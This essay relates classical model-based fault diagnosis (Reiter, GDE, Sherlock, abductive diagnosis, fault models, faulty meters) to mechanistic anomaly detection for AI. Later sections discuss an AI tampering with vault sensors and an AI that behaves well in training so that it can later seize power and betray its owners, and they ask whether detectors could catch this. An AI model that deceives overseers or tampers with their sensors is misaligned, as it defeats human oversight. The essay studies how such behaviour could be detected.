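Fermat's test picks a random number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*ⁿ leaves the remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Primes always pass. Most other numbers fail for most choices of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime meets the same condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. So a number can pass for either of two different reasons, and the test result doesn't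 show which.

In the analogy, primes correspond to a diamond that is really there, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. Someone using Fermat's test to find a prime with some further property might get a Carmichael number if that property was rare among primes and common among other numbers.

Better tests do distinguish the two, so this is not a counterexample. Christiano knew of no pair of clearly distinct mechanisms that lacked an efficient test to distinguish them. But mathematicians had Fermat's test long before they had the better ones, and there is no obvious way to derive the better tests from it automatically. A method that learned to predict the sensors might also not learn to recognize tampering. Christiano estimated about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If no efficient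 test exists, interpretability can't supply one, however well researchers understand the network.

### The smallest retraction and the worst case

Reiter's definition and Christiano's rule both choose among subsets of things one would normally rely on. Given an observation that contradicts the normality assumptions, Reiter's definition selects a smallest set of them to withdraw, regardless of how often the components fail. Christiano's rule applies before anything has visibly gone wrong. It covers every set of reasons the owner could distrust whose total weight is within a limit ε, however many reasons the set contains, and bases the decision on the least favorable set.

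Swapping the two procedures shows why this matters, though neither literature makes the swap. Suppose a technician applied the worst-case rule to the circuit of multipliers and adders, and accepted an output only if it still followed from the design no matter which one component was in doubt. The prediction F = 12 requires the first adder and the first two multipliers to work. If any one of them is in doubt, F could have any value, and the same is true of G and its components. The technician would therefore reject every output, including the correct ones.

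Under the smallest retraction, the vault's owner begins by trusting all four reasons, including tampering, and withdraws trust only when an observation requires it. An input that works through tampering fits one of the four reasons, so the owner has no cause to withdraw trust and doesn't notice the theft.

The components of a circuit produce an output together, so doubting one of them undermines the whole prediction. But the reasons in Christiano's simple case are alternatives, and an input that works through one of them doesn't need the others. He can therefore doubt the rare reasons and still keep most of the effect.

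## What it takes for a behavior to be explained

Christiano's rule flags an input when some plausibly good set of reasons fails to explain what the network did. Under Reiter's definition of a diagnosis, a hypothesis about which parts are faulty only has to be consistent with the observation and needn't explain it in Christiano's sense. Abductive diagnosis, the main rival to Reiter's approach, is stricter because it requires the hypothesis and background knowledge together to imply the observation.

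Reiter's full adder shows the difference. {X1} is a diagnosis because a fault in X1 is compatible with the observed digits, 1 and 0. But the fault doesn't imply those digits, because a faulty X1 can output anything. If it output 1, the adder would give the correct digits, 0 and 1. An abductive diagnosis has to specify that X1 output 0.

Lucas gives an example of how weak the consistency requirement is. Suppose the model of an electrical device includes its plug. If we assume the plug is out of its socket, the model no longer predicts any behavior, so nothing contradicts the observation and an unplugged device counts as a diagnosis. This is absurd if the device was running, however badly, at the time. Lucas notes that Kurt Konolige, another diagnosis researcher, calls the results of this method "excuses" because they may not explain anything causally.

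### Two batteries in series

Poole illustrates both standards with two batteries connected in series, which means their voltages add up. A normal battery supplies between 1.2 and 1.6 volts, so two normal batteries would give between 2.4 and 3.2 volts. The reading across the pair is 1.456 volts, so at least one battery is broken.

Under the consistency standard, if the first battery is normal, the second must supply between −0.144 and 0.256 volts. That is outside the normal range, so the second battery is abnormal. By the same argument, if the second is normal, the first is abnormal. There are therefore two minimal diagnoses, one in which only the first battery is abnormal and one in which only the second is.

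Neither diagnosis implies a reading of 1.456 volts, because "the second battery is broken" doesn't give its voltage. Poole's abductive version therefore uses assumptions that specify a voltage, such as "the first battery is normal and supplies 1.4 volts" and "the second is broken and supplies 0.056 volts." Together, these two assumptions imply the reading.

| | Consistency-based | Abductive |
|---|---|---|
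| Normal battery | Supplies some voltage between 1.2 and 1.6 | Supplies a stated voltage between 1.2 and 1.6 |
| Broken battery | No rule | Supplies a stated voltage outside that range |
| Batteries in series | If the pair reads *V*, the two voltages add up to *V* | If the two voltages add up to *V*, the pair reads *V* |
| Diagnoses | First broken; second broken | First broken; second broken; both broken (each with stated voltages) |

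The consistency method uses the series rule to reason from the reading to the faults, while the abductive method uses it to reason from assumed faults to the reading.

The abductive list also includes explanations in which both batteries are broken, for example at 0.728 volts each. Reiter's minimality rule excludes the double fault, but comparing the abductive explanations by set inclusion doesn't, because "broken at 0.728 volts" is a different assumption from "broken at 0.056 volts", not an addition to it. Poole points out that a fair comparison would apply parsimony to both methods. Preferring explanations with fewer faults removes the double faults from the abductive list too.

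Even how an observation is recorded depends on the method. Suppose someone puts the value 4 into a device and 16 comes out. For consistency-based diagnosis, the observation is "the input was 4 and the output was 16." For abductive diagnosis, the observation must be "if the input is 4, the output is 16," because no hypothesis about the device could imply that somebody chose to put in a 4. Poole informally asked people which version was more natural. The answers were inconclusive, but everyone said the version they opposed was not sensible.

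Poole concludes that the way to write down knowledge about a domain may always depend on how someone will use it. Rules written for one method may be useless for the other, and he found no advantage in giving a program both sets. His conclusion matters for any plan to explain a network first and decide how to use the explanation later, although he was writing only about logic and recognition tasks such as diagnosis.

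### Choosing what a diagnosis must imply

Console and Torasso combined the two standards on a continuum in *Integrating Models of Correct Behavior into Abductive Diagnosis* (1990), and developed it further in *A spectrum of logical definitions of model-based diagnosis* (1991). A diagnosis must be consistent with all the observations but has to imply only a chosen subset of them. An empty subset gives consistency-based diagnosis, and a subset containing every observation gives abductive diagnosis. Inputs and other background conditions are kept separate and need no explanation, so a diagnosis doesn't have to explain the 4 in Poole's example.

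A medical example from Lucas shows how the choice changes the answer. Influenza always causes fever, and fever always causes thirst. Influenza may also cause aching muscles, and sport always does. A patient is thirsty and has aching muscles. If we can assume only influenza and sport as starting causes, the minimal diagnoses are as follows.

| Findings that the diagnosis must imply | Minimal diagnoses |
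|---|---|
| None | Nothing is wrong |
| Thirst | Influenza |
| Thirst and aching muscles | Influenza that is also causing the aches; influenza and sport |

The first row follows from the rules, though it looks odd. Under these rules fever causes thirst, but they don't exclude thirst in a healthy person, so thirst contradicts nothing. To get influenza by the consistency method, we would have to add the reverse rules, that thirst occurs only with fever and fever only with influenza.

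Those reverse rules are true only if the model lists every cause of the finding, which is why Console and Torasso relate the choice of standard to the model's completeness. If the model omits sun exposure as a cause of thirst, for example, requiring the diagnosis to imply the thirst would wrongly attribute it to influenza in someone who has only been out in the sun. When the model includes all of a finding's causes, the stricter requirement is safe, and it rules out the diagnosis that nothing is wrong. Lucas describes a compromise that requires an explanation only for the abnormal findings.

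*An extended spectrum of logical definitions for diagnostic systems* (ten Teije and van Harmelen, 1994) generalizes Console and Torasso's spectrum further, using six adjustable parameters. According to Lucas, it also allows an approximate relation in place of strict logical implication.

### When the two standards agree

Whether a hypothesis must imply an observation or only be consistent with it sometimes makes no difference. In *Abductive and Consistency-Based Diagnosis Revisited*, Theseider Dupré treats a prediction as the set of values that a hypothesis allows, and an observation as a set of values too. The prediction is consistent with the observation if the two sets overlap, and implies it if the predicted set lies inside the observed one. If the hypothesis predicts exactly one value, any overlap puts that value inside the observed set, so consistency and implication are equivalent.

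They differ when predictions are loose. If Poole's pair of batteries had read 2.8 volts, "both are normal" would have been consistent with the reading, but that assumption predicts only a value between 2.4 and 3.2 volts. Theseider Dupré argues that the looseness comes from the model, since systems at the scale of ordinary machines behave deterministically. A real battery has a definite voltage, which "normal" doesn't specify. Sometimes the modeler doesn't know the missing detail, and sometimes they omit it for convenience.

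The omission can make a sensible diagnosis fail the abductive test. Theseider Dupré describes a tank filled by a pump, with a control system that regulates the outflow. When the pump weakens, less liquid flows in and the level starts to fall below its expected course, so the control system reduces the outflow. A model that records only whether each flow is above or below its expected value can't predict how the level will change next, because that depends on which flow has dropped more. The pump fault is therefore consistent with any later trend in the level but implies none of them.

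Theseider Dupré keeps the simple model and adds the weakest assumption needed to explain the behavior. If the level starts to recover, we assume that the outflow has dropped by more than the inflow, which means the control system is compensating for the weak pump. However, adding such assumptions can multiply the hypotheses, an objection another researcher had raised against Poole's numbered assumptions.

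### Right answers for wrong reasons

In the circuit of multipliers and adders, all three multipliers should output 6. Suppose they output 7, 5 and 7 instead, and both adders work. The first adder gives 7 + 5 = 12 and the second gives 5 + 7 = 12. Both outputs are correct, so nothing contradicts the design, and by Reiter's Proposition 3.2 the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set, even though all three multipliers are wrong.

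Requiring a hypothesis to imply the outputs doesn't help. Working components determine the outputs exactly, so the hypothesis that all five work implies 12 and 12. An abductive program could also propose that three multipliers are faulty and give wrong values that still lead to 12 and 12, but any preference for fewer faults would discard that hypothesis.

Measuring the wires inside the circuit reveals the problem:

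| Readings | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|
| F = 12 and G = 12 | No faults |
| Also X = 7 | {A1, M1}, {A2, M1, M2}, {M1, M2, M3} |
| Also Y = 5 | {A2, M1, M2}, {M1, M2, M3} |
| Also Z = 7 | {M1, M2, M3} |

X reads 7, so M1 is broken. A1 should then have output 13 if M2 was working, so either A1 added wrongly or M2 output 5. If M2 output 5, G can be correct only if M3 or A2 also made an error. The remaining two readings settle which parts are broken.

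This coincidence is very unlikely in a circuit that fails by accident. M2's error reaches both adders, so M1 and M3 must each cancel it exactly. If each multiplier fails independently with probability 0.01, and a broken one is equally likely to produce any of 15 wrong values, the chance of this coincidence is at most 1 in 225 million. The figure doesn't apply to the vault, because there a thief arranges the coincidence.

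In *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, Cordier, Dague and colleagues use the same circuit to compare Reiter's method with the usual one in control engineering. Control engineers derive equations that contain only measured quantities, such as G = B × D + C × E. When such an equation holds, they assume by default that every component involved in it is working. Cordier and colleagues call this the exoneration assumption and point out that the inference is unsound.

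With F = 10 and G = 12, exoneration clears A2, M2 and M3, which leaves A1, M1 or both as possible faults. Reiter's method also keeps {A2, M2} and {M2, M3} as diagnoses. In de Kleer and Williams's long example, A2 and M2 had actually failed, so exoneration would have ruled out the true diagnosis after two readings. With multiplier outputs of 7, 5 and 7, every equation holds and exoneration clears all five components.

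An empty diagnosis in Reiter's method is a weaker claim, though how much weaker depends on what "normal" means. Poole distinguishes two uses. In the first, which he attributes to de Kleer, a component is normal if it always works correctly. No single test can establish that, so an empty diagnosis means only that any part might still be faulty. In the second, a component is normal if it gives the right answer on this occasion. An empty diagnosis then means that all five parts worked this time. That is the most parsimonious conclusion, but it is false here. Christiano's "normal reason" is closer to the second use, since a detector evaluates one input at a time.

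Faults also cancel in physical systems. Kościelny and Bartyś (2025), in *Investigating the Problem of Misdiagnosis in Model-Based Fault Diagnosis*, call this one of the important unsolved problems in diagnosis. In their system of two connected tanks, a leak removes liquid from the first tank while a partial blockage in the connecting pipe holds liquid back. If the two amounts are equal, the flows in and out of the first tank still balance. An equation covering both tanks can reveal the leak, because a blockage between them doesn't lose any liquid.

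Lucas gives a medical example with the same structure. A lung infection normally causes fever, but usually not in a patient who also has Cushing's disease, a hormonal disorder. That patient's normal temperature is a result of both illnesses.

### How much the usual reasons must account for

Of the two classical standards, the abductive one is closer to anomaly detection, though the sources on anomaly detection don't make this comparison. The talk *Heuristic Arguments* uses the features that explain a model's good performance on the trusted set to predict its reward on a new input. The detector flags the input if those features can't account for a high reward, even if they are compatible with one.

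Consistency would be too weak a requirement even if every activation were available. The reading X = 7 exposed the faulty multiplier because the wire should carry 6 under the design. A network's usual explanation describes the mechanisms that operate on the trusted set, but it needn't rule out others. If a new mechanism produces the picture of the diamond, the picture may therefore be consistent with the explanation even though the usual mechanisms don't account for it.

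Unlike an abductive program, the detector doesn't look for a better hypothesis when the usual one fails. It also can't require strict implication. Suppose a network's score for "the diamond will appear" averages 10 on the trusted set and is 20 on a new input. The usual reasons account for 6 points of the increase, and something new accounts for 4. The usual explanation would pass a consistency test, since the 6 points it explains don't rule out 4 from elsewhere. It would fail a test of strict implication, because the usual reasons only bring the score to 16. But it would also fail that test if it accounted for 9.9 of the 10 points, and in a large network almost every input might leave some small remainder.

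Christiano's proposal for the Alignment Research Center therefore measures the share of the effect that the usual reasons explain, which is 60 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second. Console and Torasso's spectrum doesn't allow for such a measure. The user can choose which observations a diagnosis must imply, but the diagnosis either implies each one or doesn't.

However, a share can be hard to define. One of Christiano's test problems is a detector for a square in the middle of an image. It usually responds because someone drew a square there, but occasionally four unrelated lines happen to form one. Suppose instead that someone drew a square, noise erased one side, and a stray line replaced it. The usual reason now explains only part of the response, yet the detector responds only if it finds all four sides.

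The drawn square accounts for three of the four sides, so its share of the count is 75 percent. Its share of the answer is less clear. With either the drawn square (the usual reason) or the stray line alone, the answer would be "no," which suggests that neither explains anything. Christiano acknowledges that real explanations won't divide neatly into separate parts and says the method needs a nonlinear form of attribution. Until someone supplies one, an input like this could pass or fail depending on whether the owner measures the count or the answer.

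When the multipliers output 7, 5 and 7, their errors cancel, leaving no overall difference to divide into shares. A detector therefore has to compare the separate contributions first.

The result also depends on how broadly the explanation describes the usual reason, much as Theseider Dupré's results depend on how much detail the model includes. In the LessWrong post *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center expects false alarms whenever a robber uses a somewhat different drilling machine from the ones in the trusted set. Colleagues there expected that only something more outlandish would cause a false alarm. The post also describes an easier problem that the center often studies instead, where the right answer is whatever a slow, trusted model outputs and an anomaly is any case where a faster model's output would differ. This definition avoids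 having to decide what counts as a usual reason, but it no longer treats a right answer reached for a wrong reason as an anomaly.

A broad description creates the opposite risk. An AI system might behave well in training only because this helps it gain power later, then betray its owners once it is in use. The former researcher argues that the betrayal could count as happening for the usual reason, since the system was always doing whatever served its long-term aims. Christiano hopes a detector could still distinguish the betrayal from the earlier good behavior. The system's answers on the trusted set vary with its beliefs about the world while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed, whereas its answers in the betrayal vary because its strategy does. Whether a detector would catch the betrayal then depends on whether the explanation includes the decision to be honest or only the aim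 behind it.

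## Fault models and faults nobody anticipated

Reiter's rule for an and-gate describes only a working gate, so a faulty one may output anything. Researchers call such a description a weak fault model. A strong fault model adds rules for how a part behaves after it fails, for example that a burned-out bulb stays dark.

A weak model can be used to detect faults that nobody foresaw, because any behavior that contradicts the specification indicates a fault. But the model also allows every conceivable way of failing equally, including ways in which no real part could fail.

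### A bulb that lights without power

Sebastian Iwanowski of FH Wedel teaches the problem with a battery B and three bulbs, L1, L2 and L3. Suppose the bulbs are connected in parallel, so a working battery puts voltage across all three. L1 and L2 are dark, and L3 is lit.

Most people would say that L1 and L2 have burned out. GDE works from two rules: a normal battery supplies voltage, and a normal bulb is lit exactly when there is voltage across it. With these observations, the rules give four minimal conflicts:

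- {B, L1} and {B, L2}, because a working battery would light a working bulb, and both bulbs are dark.
- {L1, L3} and {L2, L3}, because if L3 works, its light shows that there is voltage, which would also light a working L1 or L2.

The minimal hitting sets are {L1, L2} and {B, L3}. Under {B, L3}, the battery is dead but L3 still shines. The model allows this because it has no rule for how a faulty bulb behaves. If all four parts fail equally often, GDE gives the two diagnoses the same probability.

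Iwanowski points out that some programs can do worse because they apply a rule only when they already have a value for its input. After assuming that the battery is faulty, such a program has no value for the voltage, so it never applies the rules for the bulbs and never detects that L3 disagrees with L1 and L2. It returns a diagnosis in which the only fault is a dead battery and all three bulbs work, even though one of them is lit.

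*"Physical Negation" Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine* (Struss and Dressler, 1989) extended GDE to remove hypotheses of this kind. The extended program, GDE+, also checks whether the supposed faults would explain the observations. For the bulbs, it is enough to add the rule that a faulty bulb is dark. L3 is lit, so it must be working. There must then be voltage across all three bulbs, so L1 and L2 must be faulty, and {B, L3} is no longer a diagnosis. If we also add the rule that a faulty battery supplies no voltage, the battery must be working.

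Unlike GDE, GDE+ can prove that a part works, but the proof is only as good as the list of faults behind it.

Suppose L3 is really an emergency lamp with its own small cell, which nobody recorded, and battery B is dead. The hypothesis that looked absurd is now true, because B has failed and L3 lights when its specification requires it to be dark. GDE still lists {B, L3}. The strong model excludes it and classes the dead battery as working, so a technician who follows the model replaces two good bulbs. Williams (2003), one of GDE's two creators, warns in his lecture notes that fault models are often incomplete and that relying on them may clear broken parts.

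To exclude absurd diagnoses without listing faults, Friedrich and colleagues proposed rules about what no part can do, working or not, in *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models* (1990). One such rule would be that no bulb is lit without voltage. This rule also implies that L1 and L2 are faulty, but it leaves open whether L3 has some other defect, such as being too dim. They showed that, for descriptions in a restricted logical form, finding a first diagnosis takes polynomial time with such rules but can take exponential time with fault models. This method would also fail on the emergency lamp, because the rule is false for that lamp.

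In a doctoral thesis, Collins (1994) describes the same trade-off in earlier methods, which either depended on explicit fault models or tended to produce unintuitive results. Collins instead models the broken device with a general theory of physical processes, which has to be broad enough to cover whatever went wrong.

### Sherlock's three inverters

In *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (1989), de Kleer and Williams kept the list of faults but allowed for faults missing from it. Their program Sherlock, an extension of GDE, gives each part several behavioral modes, some good and some faulty. A diagnosis assigns one mode to each part.

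In one example, three inverters are connected in a row and the input is 0. If all three worked, they would output 1, 0 and 1 in turn, but the measured final output is 0. If we don't know how inverters fail, each is equally likely to be the faulty one.

Suppose we learn that inverters almost always fail by getting stuck at 1. The first inverter should output 1 anyway, so sticking there would change nothing. If the last one were stuck at 1, the reading would be 1. That leaves the middle inverter: if it outputs 1 instead of 0, the last inverter turns that 1 into the observed 0.

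In a longer version, the last inverter has a different design and usually sticks at 0. Each inverter works with probability 0.99, sticks at its usual value with probability 0.008, and sticks at the other value with probability 0.001. The remaining 0.001 belongs to the unknown mode, which covers every failure that nobody listed.

The table gives the probabilities after the wrong output and after a second test, in which the input is 1 and the output is correctly 0. It leaves out multiple faults, which are far less likely.

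| Hypothesis | After the wrong output | After the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Middle inverter stuck at 1 | 0.432 | 0.450 |
| Last inverter stuck at 0 | 0.432 | 0.450 |
| First inverter stuck at 0 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| One particular inverter in the unknown mode | 0.027 | 0.014 |

The modes also help Sherlock choose what to measure next. On GDE's scoring scale, where lower is better, the wire between the middle and last inverters scores 0.31 after the first test, because measuring it separates the two leading hypotheses. The wire after the first inverter scores 0.72. If all faults were equally likely, the two wires would be equally informative.

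Fault models are useful even to a technician who only needs to know which part to replace. If a reading rules out a part's most common fault, that part is much less likely to be faulty.

### A mode that no reading can contradict

Sherlock has no rules for the unknown mode, so the mode predicts nothing and no reading can refute it. Its low prior probability keeps it from ranking first just because it can't be ruled out. Under GDE's 1/*m* rule, each reading of a wire that can carry 0 or 1 halves the probability of a hypothesis that makes no prediction, so after the wrong output each unknown-mode hypothesis had a sixteenth of the probability of either leading one. The second test gave the result that all the stuck-at hypotheses predicted, so the unknown mode's probability halved again relative to theirs, although the test ruled nothing out.

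The unknown mode matters when a part has a fault that isn't among Sherlock's listed modes. Suppose a single inverter's output has shorted to its input. An input of 0 gives an output of 0, which rules out "working" and "stuck at 1." An input of 1 then gives an output of 1, which rules out "stuck at 0," because Sherlock requires a faulty part to stay in the same mode throughout the tests. Only the unknown mode is left, so its probability is now 1, however small it was at the start. Without that mode, no hypothesis would survive. De Kleer and Williams write that early programs in this position either began making useless measurements or stopped without finding the fault.

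The extra modes make the search much larger. Ten parts that are each either good or faulty have 1,024 combinations, while ten parts with four modes each have 1,048,576. Sherlock therefore focuses on the most probable hypotheses, usually five, and ignores any less than a hundredth as probable as the best. So if the unknown mode has a very low prior, the search won't include it until readings have ruled out the familiar faults.

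De Kleer and Williams report that Struss argued against using both probabilities and an unknown mode, and preferred to introduce specific fault models only when the reasoning required them. De Kleer and colleagues concede that, in purely logical terms, the rules that mention the unknown mode convey no information. If a faulty part might do anything, knowing that it is faulty implies nothing about its output. The list of faults helps Sherlock only because the modes have probabilities.

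### When adding a fault makes a diagnosis impossible

Under a weak model, the minimal diagnoses determine all the others. If {X1} is a diagnosis of the full adder, so is {X1} with any other gates added, because the model allows a faulty gate to behave correctly. De Kleer and colleagues showed that when fault models are included, a diagnosis with more gates added may not be a diagnosis.

Their example has two inverters, I1 and I2, in series. The input is 0, so the output should be 0, but it is 1. With a weak model there are three diagnoses: I1 is faulty, I2 is faulty, or both are. Now suppose an inverter can fail in only two ways. Its output can stick at 0, or it can short and pass its input through unchanged.

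If I2 is faulty, it can't be stuck at 0, because it is outputting 1. It must have shorted, so it must be receiving a 1 from I1. Since I1's input is 0, it sends a 1 if it is working and a 0 in either fault mode. The two inverters therefore can't both be faulty. The minimal diagnoses are still {I1} and {I2}, but {I1, I2} is no longer a diagnosis.

To say exactly when this happens, de Kleer and colleagues widen the notion of a conflict. A conflict is now any statement of the form "this part is faulty, or that part is working, or …" that follows from the system description and the observation. It is positive if every clause in it asserts a fault. The conflicts in the circuit of multipliers and adders are all positive. The fault models for the two inverters add one that isn't:

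¬AB(I1) ∨ ¬AB(I2),

which means that at least one inverter works.

Their Theorem 4 states that adding faulty parts to a minimal diagnosis always gives another diagnosis if and only if all the minimal conflicts are positive. The "if" direction is easy. A positive conflict requires at least one of its members to be faulty, so a hypothesis that satisfies it still satisfies it when more parts are blamed.

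For the other direction, suppose a minimal conflict includes at least one "is working" clause. Because it is minimal, its "is faulty" clauses alone aren't a conflict, so some minimal diagnosis treats all the parts they name as normal. If we enlarge that diagnosis by blaming every part those clauses don't name, every clause of the conflict is false, so the enlarged set isn't a diagnosis.

A weak model yields only positive conflicts, so listing the minimal diagnoses is enough. Sherlock's unknown mode also restores this property. If I2 can fail in some unlisted way, it can output 1 whatever I1 sends, so it is again possible that both inverters are faulty.

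For the remaining cases, de Kleer and colleagues introduce kernel diagnoses. A partial diagnosis labels some parts as faulty or normal, leaves the others open, and stays consistent however we fill in the open labels. A kernel diagnosis is a partial diagnosis that would lose this property if we removed any of its labels. Together, the kernel diagnoses cover exactly the set of all diagnoses.

| Device and model | Kernel diagnoses |
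|---|---|
| Two inverters, weak model | I1 faulty; I2 faulty |
| Two inverters that can only short or stick at 0 | I1 faulty and I2 normal; I1 normal and I2 faulty |
| Battery and bulbs, weak model | L1 and L2 faulty; B and L3 faulty |
| Battery and bulbs, where faulty bulbs are dark | L1 and L2 faulty and L3 normal |

In the last row the battery's label is open because L3's light shows only that there is voltage, and a faulty battery might still supply some if the model has no rule for how it fails. De Kleer and colleagues warn that a device can have exponentially more kernel diagnoses than diagnoses, so listing the kernel diagnoses doesn't always give a shorter list, even though each entry is shorter.

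### Alibis

Exoneration also restricts what a faulty part can do, but it doesn't need a list of faults. Olivier Raiman's program TRIAL counts a part as faulty only if it gives a wrong output on the current inputs. An inverter is then normal if and only if its output is the opposite of its input.

Suppose the two inverters receive 0 and correctly output 0. If only one of them had made an error, the final output would be wrong, so either both worked or both failed. Raiman calls each an alibi for the other. A weak model would also allow either inverter to be faulty alone.

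Raiman's rule is weaker than the control engineers' exoneration assumption, which would clear both inverters. Under Raiman's rule, the empty diagnosis is still the minimal one, but {I1, I2} remains possible.

In the circuit of multipliers and adders, with F = 10 and G = 12, two-way rules leave the four minimal diagnoses unchanged but exclude some larger ones. For example, the weak model allows A1 and M2 to be the only faulty components. The two-way rules exclude this because a faulty M2 must send a wrong value to A2, and G can then be correct only if A2 or M3 is also faulty. There are now six kernel diagnoses. In one of them, A1 is faulty, A2, M2 and M3 are normal, and M1 can be either.

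Since a part counts as normal whenever it gives the right answer on the current inputs, an alibi is good for those inputs only.

### New mechanisms and bad mechanisms

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a weak fault model, although its literature doesn't describe it that way. The usual explanation covers the network's behavior on the trusted set, and nobody has to write rules for misbehavior. Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, says the idea is attractive because it might detect bad behavior without anyone having to know exactly what that behavior looks like.

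Weak models have a different drawback in each field. A circuit's specification defines correct behavior, so any part that departs from it is faulty, and the only doubt is which part did. The explanation of a network usually describes what happened on the trusted set, so a departure from it is new but not necessarily bad.

Christiano's 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center sets out the problem with three ways in which the diamond can stay on camera:

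1. Nobody tries to steal it.
2. Someone tries, and a clever defense stops them.
3. Someone tampers with the sensors.

If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, the usual explanation covers only the case in which nobody tries to steal the diamond. A detector that can recognize tampering as a different mechanism can probably recognize the clever defense as different too, and it will treat both as equally suspicious. Christiano's limit ε can't separate them, because the rule depends only on how much each reason contributes on the trusted set, and neither contributes noticeably there.

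In an early comment on the post, a reader called Vaniver responded to the Alignment Research Center's example of keeping a diamond where it is. Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, such as asking an AI for a safe cancer cure, we *want* the AI to do things for unusual reasons. If the method fails in such cases, that is a central obstacle.

The former researcher who expected an unfamiliar drilling machine to cause false alarms, and who left the center in January 2025, illustrates the difficulty with another example. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place. Nothing like this happened in the trusted set. The former researcher finds it hard to believe that any boundary could include the nanobot battle in "the usual reason" and still exclude sensor tampering.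 Colleagues agreed that a detector working only from examples would sometimes raise false alarms in cases this strange. One who was still at the center called false alarms one of the most serious objections, but added that Christiano still seemed to think they could be overcome.

Christiano gives three replies in his post, in increasing order of importance. The first is that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable. It might protect the diamond with a plan that no human could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera for the usual reason. This reply is plausible for a plan that keeps thieves from reaching the vault, but it doesn't help with a cancer cure that works in a new way.

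Christiano's second reply is that false alarms are acceptable for some purposes. If the concern is an AI that behaves well in training and later acts against its owners, people can examine every flagged case, and if the alarm was justified, they can shut the system down and retrain it on that case. Christiano concedes that this may not be enough when the stakes are high, because even a brief shutdown could be catastrophic or people might be unable to judge the flagged case. The reply also depends on alarms being rare, and the former researcher and the center disagreed about whether they would be.

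He thinks the most important reply is that using more than one sensor to pick out the diamond's safety may solve the problem.

### What a list of bad mechanisms would add

Another possible remedy, drawn from the history of diagnosis, is to pair the usual explanation with a list of known tricks. The sources on anomaly detection discussed here don't develop this approach, but Sherlock's calculations indicate roughly what to expect.

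Suppose the picture of the diamond can come from the usual mechanism (prior probability 0.98), from a looped recording (0.01), or from something unknown (0.01). A test of the network's activations has ten possible results. The usual mechanism always gives result 1, and the loop always gives result 2. We don't know what the unknown mode would give, so we assign each result a probability of 0.1 in that case. If the test gives result 2, the probability of a loop is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91 percent. The owner then has reason to suspect a loop, whereas a model of the usual mechanism alone would have shown only that something was abnormal.

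If the test gives result 7, only the unknown mode is left. It contains the nanobot defense and every kind of tampering that nobody has thought of. If we split it into "unknown and harmless" and "unknown and harmful," each half would give every result a probability of one tenth, because neither predicts any particular result. No reading could then change the ratio between their probabilities from what the owner assumed at the start.

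A detector that had only the list of tricks, with no usual explanation and no unknown mode, would pass the input, because result 7 matches nothing on the list. Williams warned about this mistake, and a thief who knew the list could cause it deliberately.

A list of harmless mechanisms would instead reduce false alarms. After people have examined a clever defense and approved it, they can add cases like it to the trusted set, and similar defenses should then pass. People still have to review each new kind of false alarm once.

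Friedrich and colleagues' approach looks more promising in principle. The vault's counterpart to "no bulb is lit without voltage" might be that a picture counts as showing the diamond only if light from that diamond produced it. This rule would exclude looped recordings, fakes and tricks nobody has invented yet, but would still allow the nanobot defense. To apply it, however, the owner would have to find the part of the network that represents the diamond's location, and if they could do that, they could check directly whether the diamond was still in the vault.

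## When the sensors may be at fault

Every conflict in the circuit of multipliers and adders starts from the statement that F is 10, but the technician knows only that a meter shows 10. Reiter's theory takes observations as facts, so if the meter is wrong, a program that follows the theory will report a working multiplier or adder as faulty. The vault's owner depends on instruments even more, because the cameras are the only evidence that the diamond is still there.

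### Meters as components

The standard repair gives each sensor a name and a normality assumption of its own. For a meter SF on output F, the rule is

¬AB(SF) → reading(SF) = F.

If the meter is not abnormal, its reading equals the true value. The observation is now "SF reads 10," which is true whether or not the meter works. Inferring the value of F from this reading requires assuming that the meter is not abnormal, and a diagnostician can withdraw that assumption.

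Suppose G has a meter too, called SG, and the readings are again 10 and 12. Each of the old conflicts gains the meters it relied on:

{SF, A1, M1, M2} and {SF, SG, A1, A2, M1, M3}.

The second conflict includes both meters because it reasons backward from F and compares the result with G. The minimal hitting sets of these two conflicts, and so the minimal diagnoses, are

{SF}, {A1}, {M1}, {M2, SG}, {M2, A2} and {M2, M3}.

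Four of these are the earlier diagnoses. Under {SF}, the circuit works and F is really 12. Under {M2, SG}, M2 outputs 4, both circuit outputs are really 10, and SG wrongly shows the expected 12.

If all seven parts fail with probability 0.01, and we consider only these six diagnoses, SF, A1 and M1 each have a probability of about 0.33. If meters fail five times as often, SF rises to 0.72 and A1 falls to 0.14, so the technician should check the meter before replacing anything. A second meter on F would help. If it shows 12, SF is the only single fault that fits. If it also shows 10, blaming the meters would require both to be faulty.

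### Meters that are slightly off

A working meter also has some error. Poole considers a voltmeter whose error is always smaller than a known limit, ε, and writes the rule once for each kind of diagnosis. In the consistency-based version, a reading of *V* implies that the battery's true voltage is within ε of *V*. In the abductive version, the program may assume a particular error *E* smaller than ε, and a true voltage of *V* then implies a reading of *V* + *E*.

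Poole's two batteries in series give at least 2.4 volts when both are normal. If a perfect meter shows 2.35, at least one battery is abnormal. If the meter can be off by ε = 0.1 volts, the true voltage could be as high as 2.45, so the reading is consistent with both batteries being normal. A reading of 1.456 still proves a fault, because the true voltage is then at most 1.556. The tolerance prevents false alarms from small meter errors, but it can also cause small faults to be missed.

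Poole's rule assumes that the meter works. If the needle were stuck at 1.456, the program would still diagnose a faulty battery. Combining his limit with a normality assumption allows for both measurement error and a broken meter. The rule then becomes that if the meter is not abnormal, its reading is within ε of the true voltage.

### Sensor faults in spacecraft

In *Diagnostic Tolerance for Missing Sensor Data*, Scarl argues that engineers should treat a sensor "like any other component," and compares the work this takes with writing rules. Suppose four identical sensors measure the same quantity. A typical rule is that if P, Q and R agree and S differs, S is faulty. A rule-based system needs one such rule for each sensor, another for when all four agree, and further versions for every combination of sensors that have already failed. Scarl counts 48 rules. A model needs four short descriptions,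 each stating that a sensor reads the quantity it measures.

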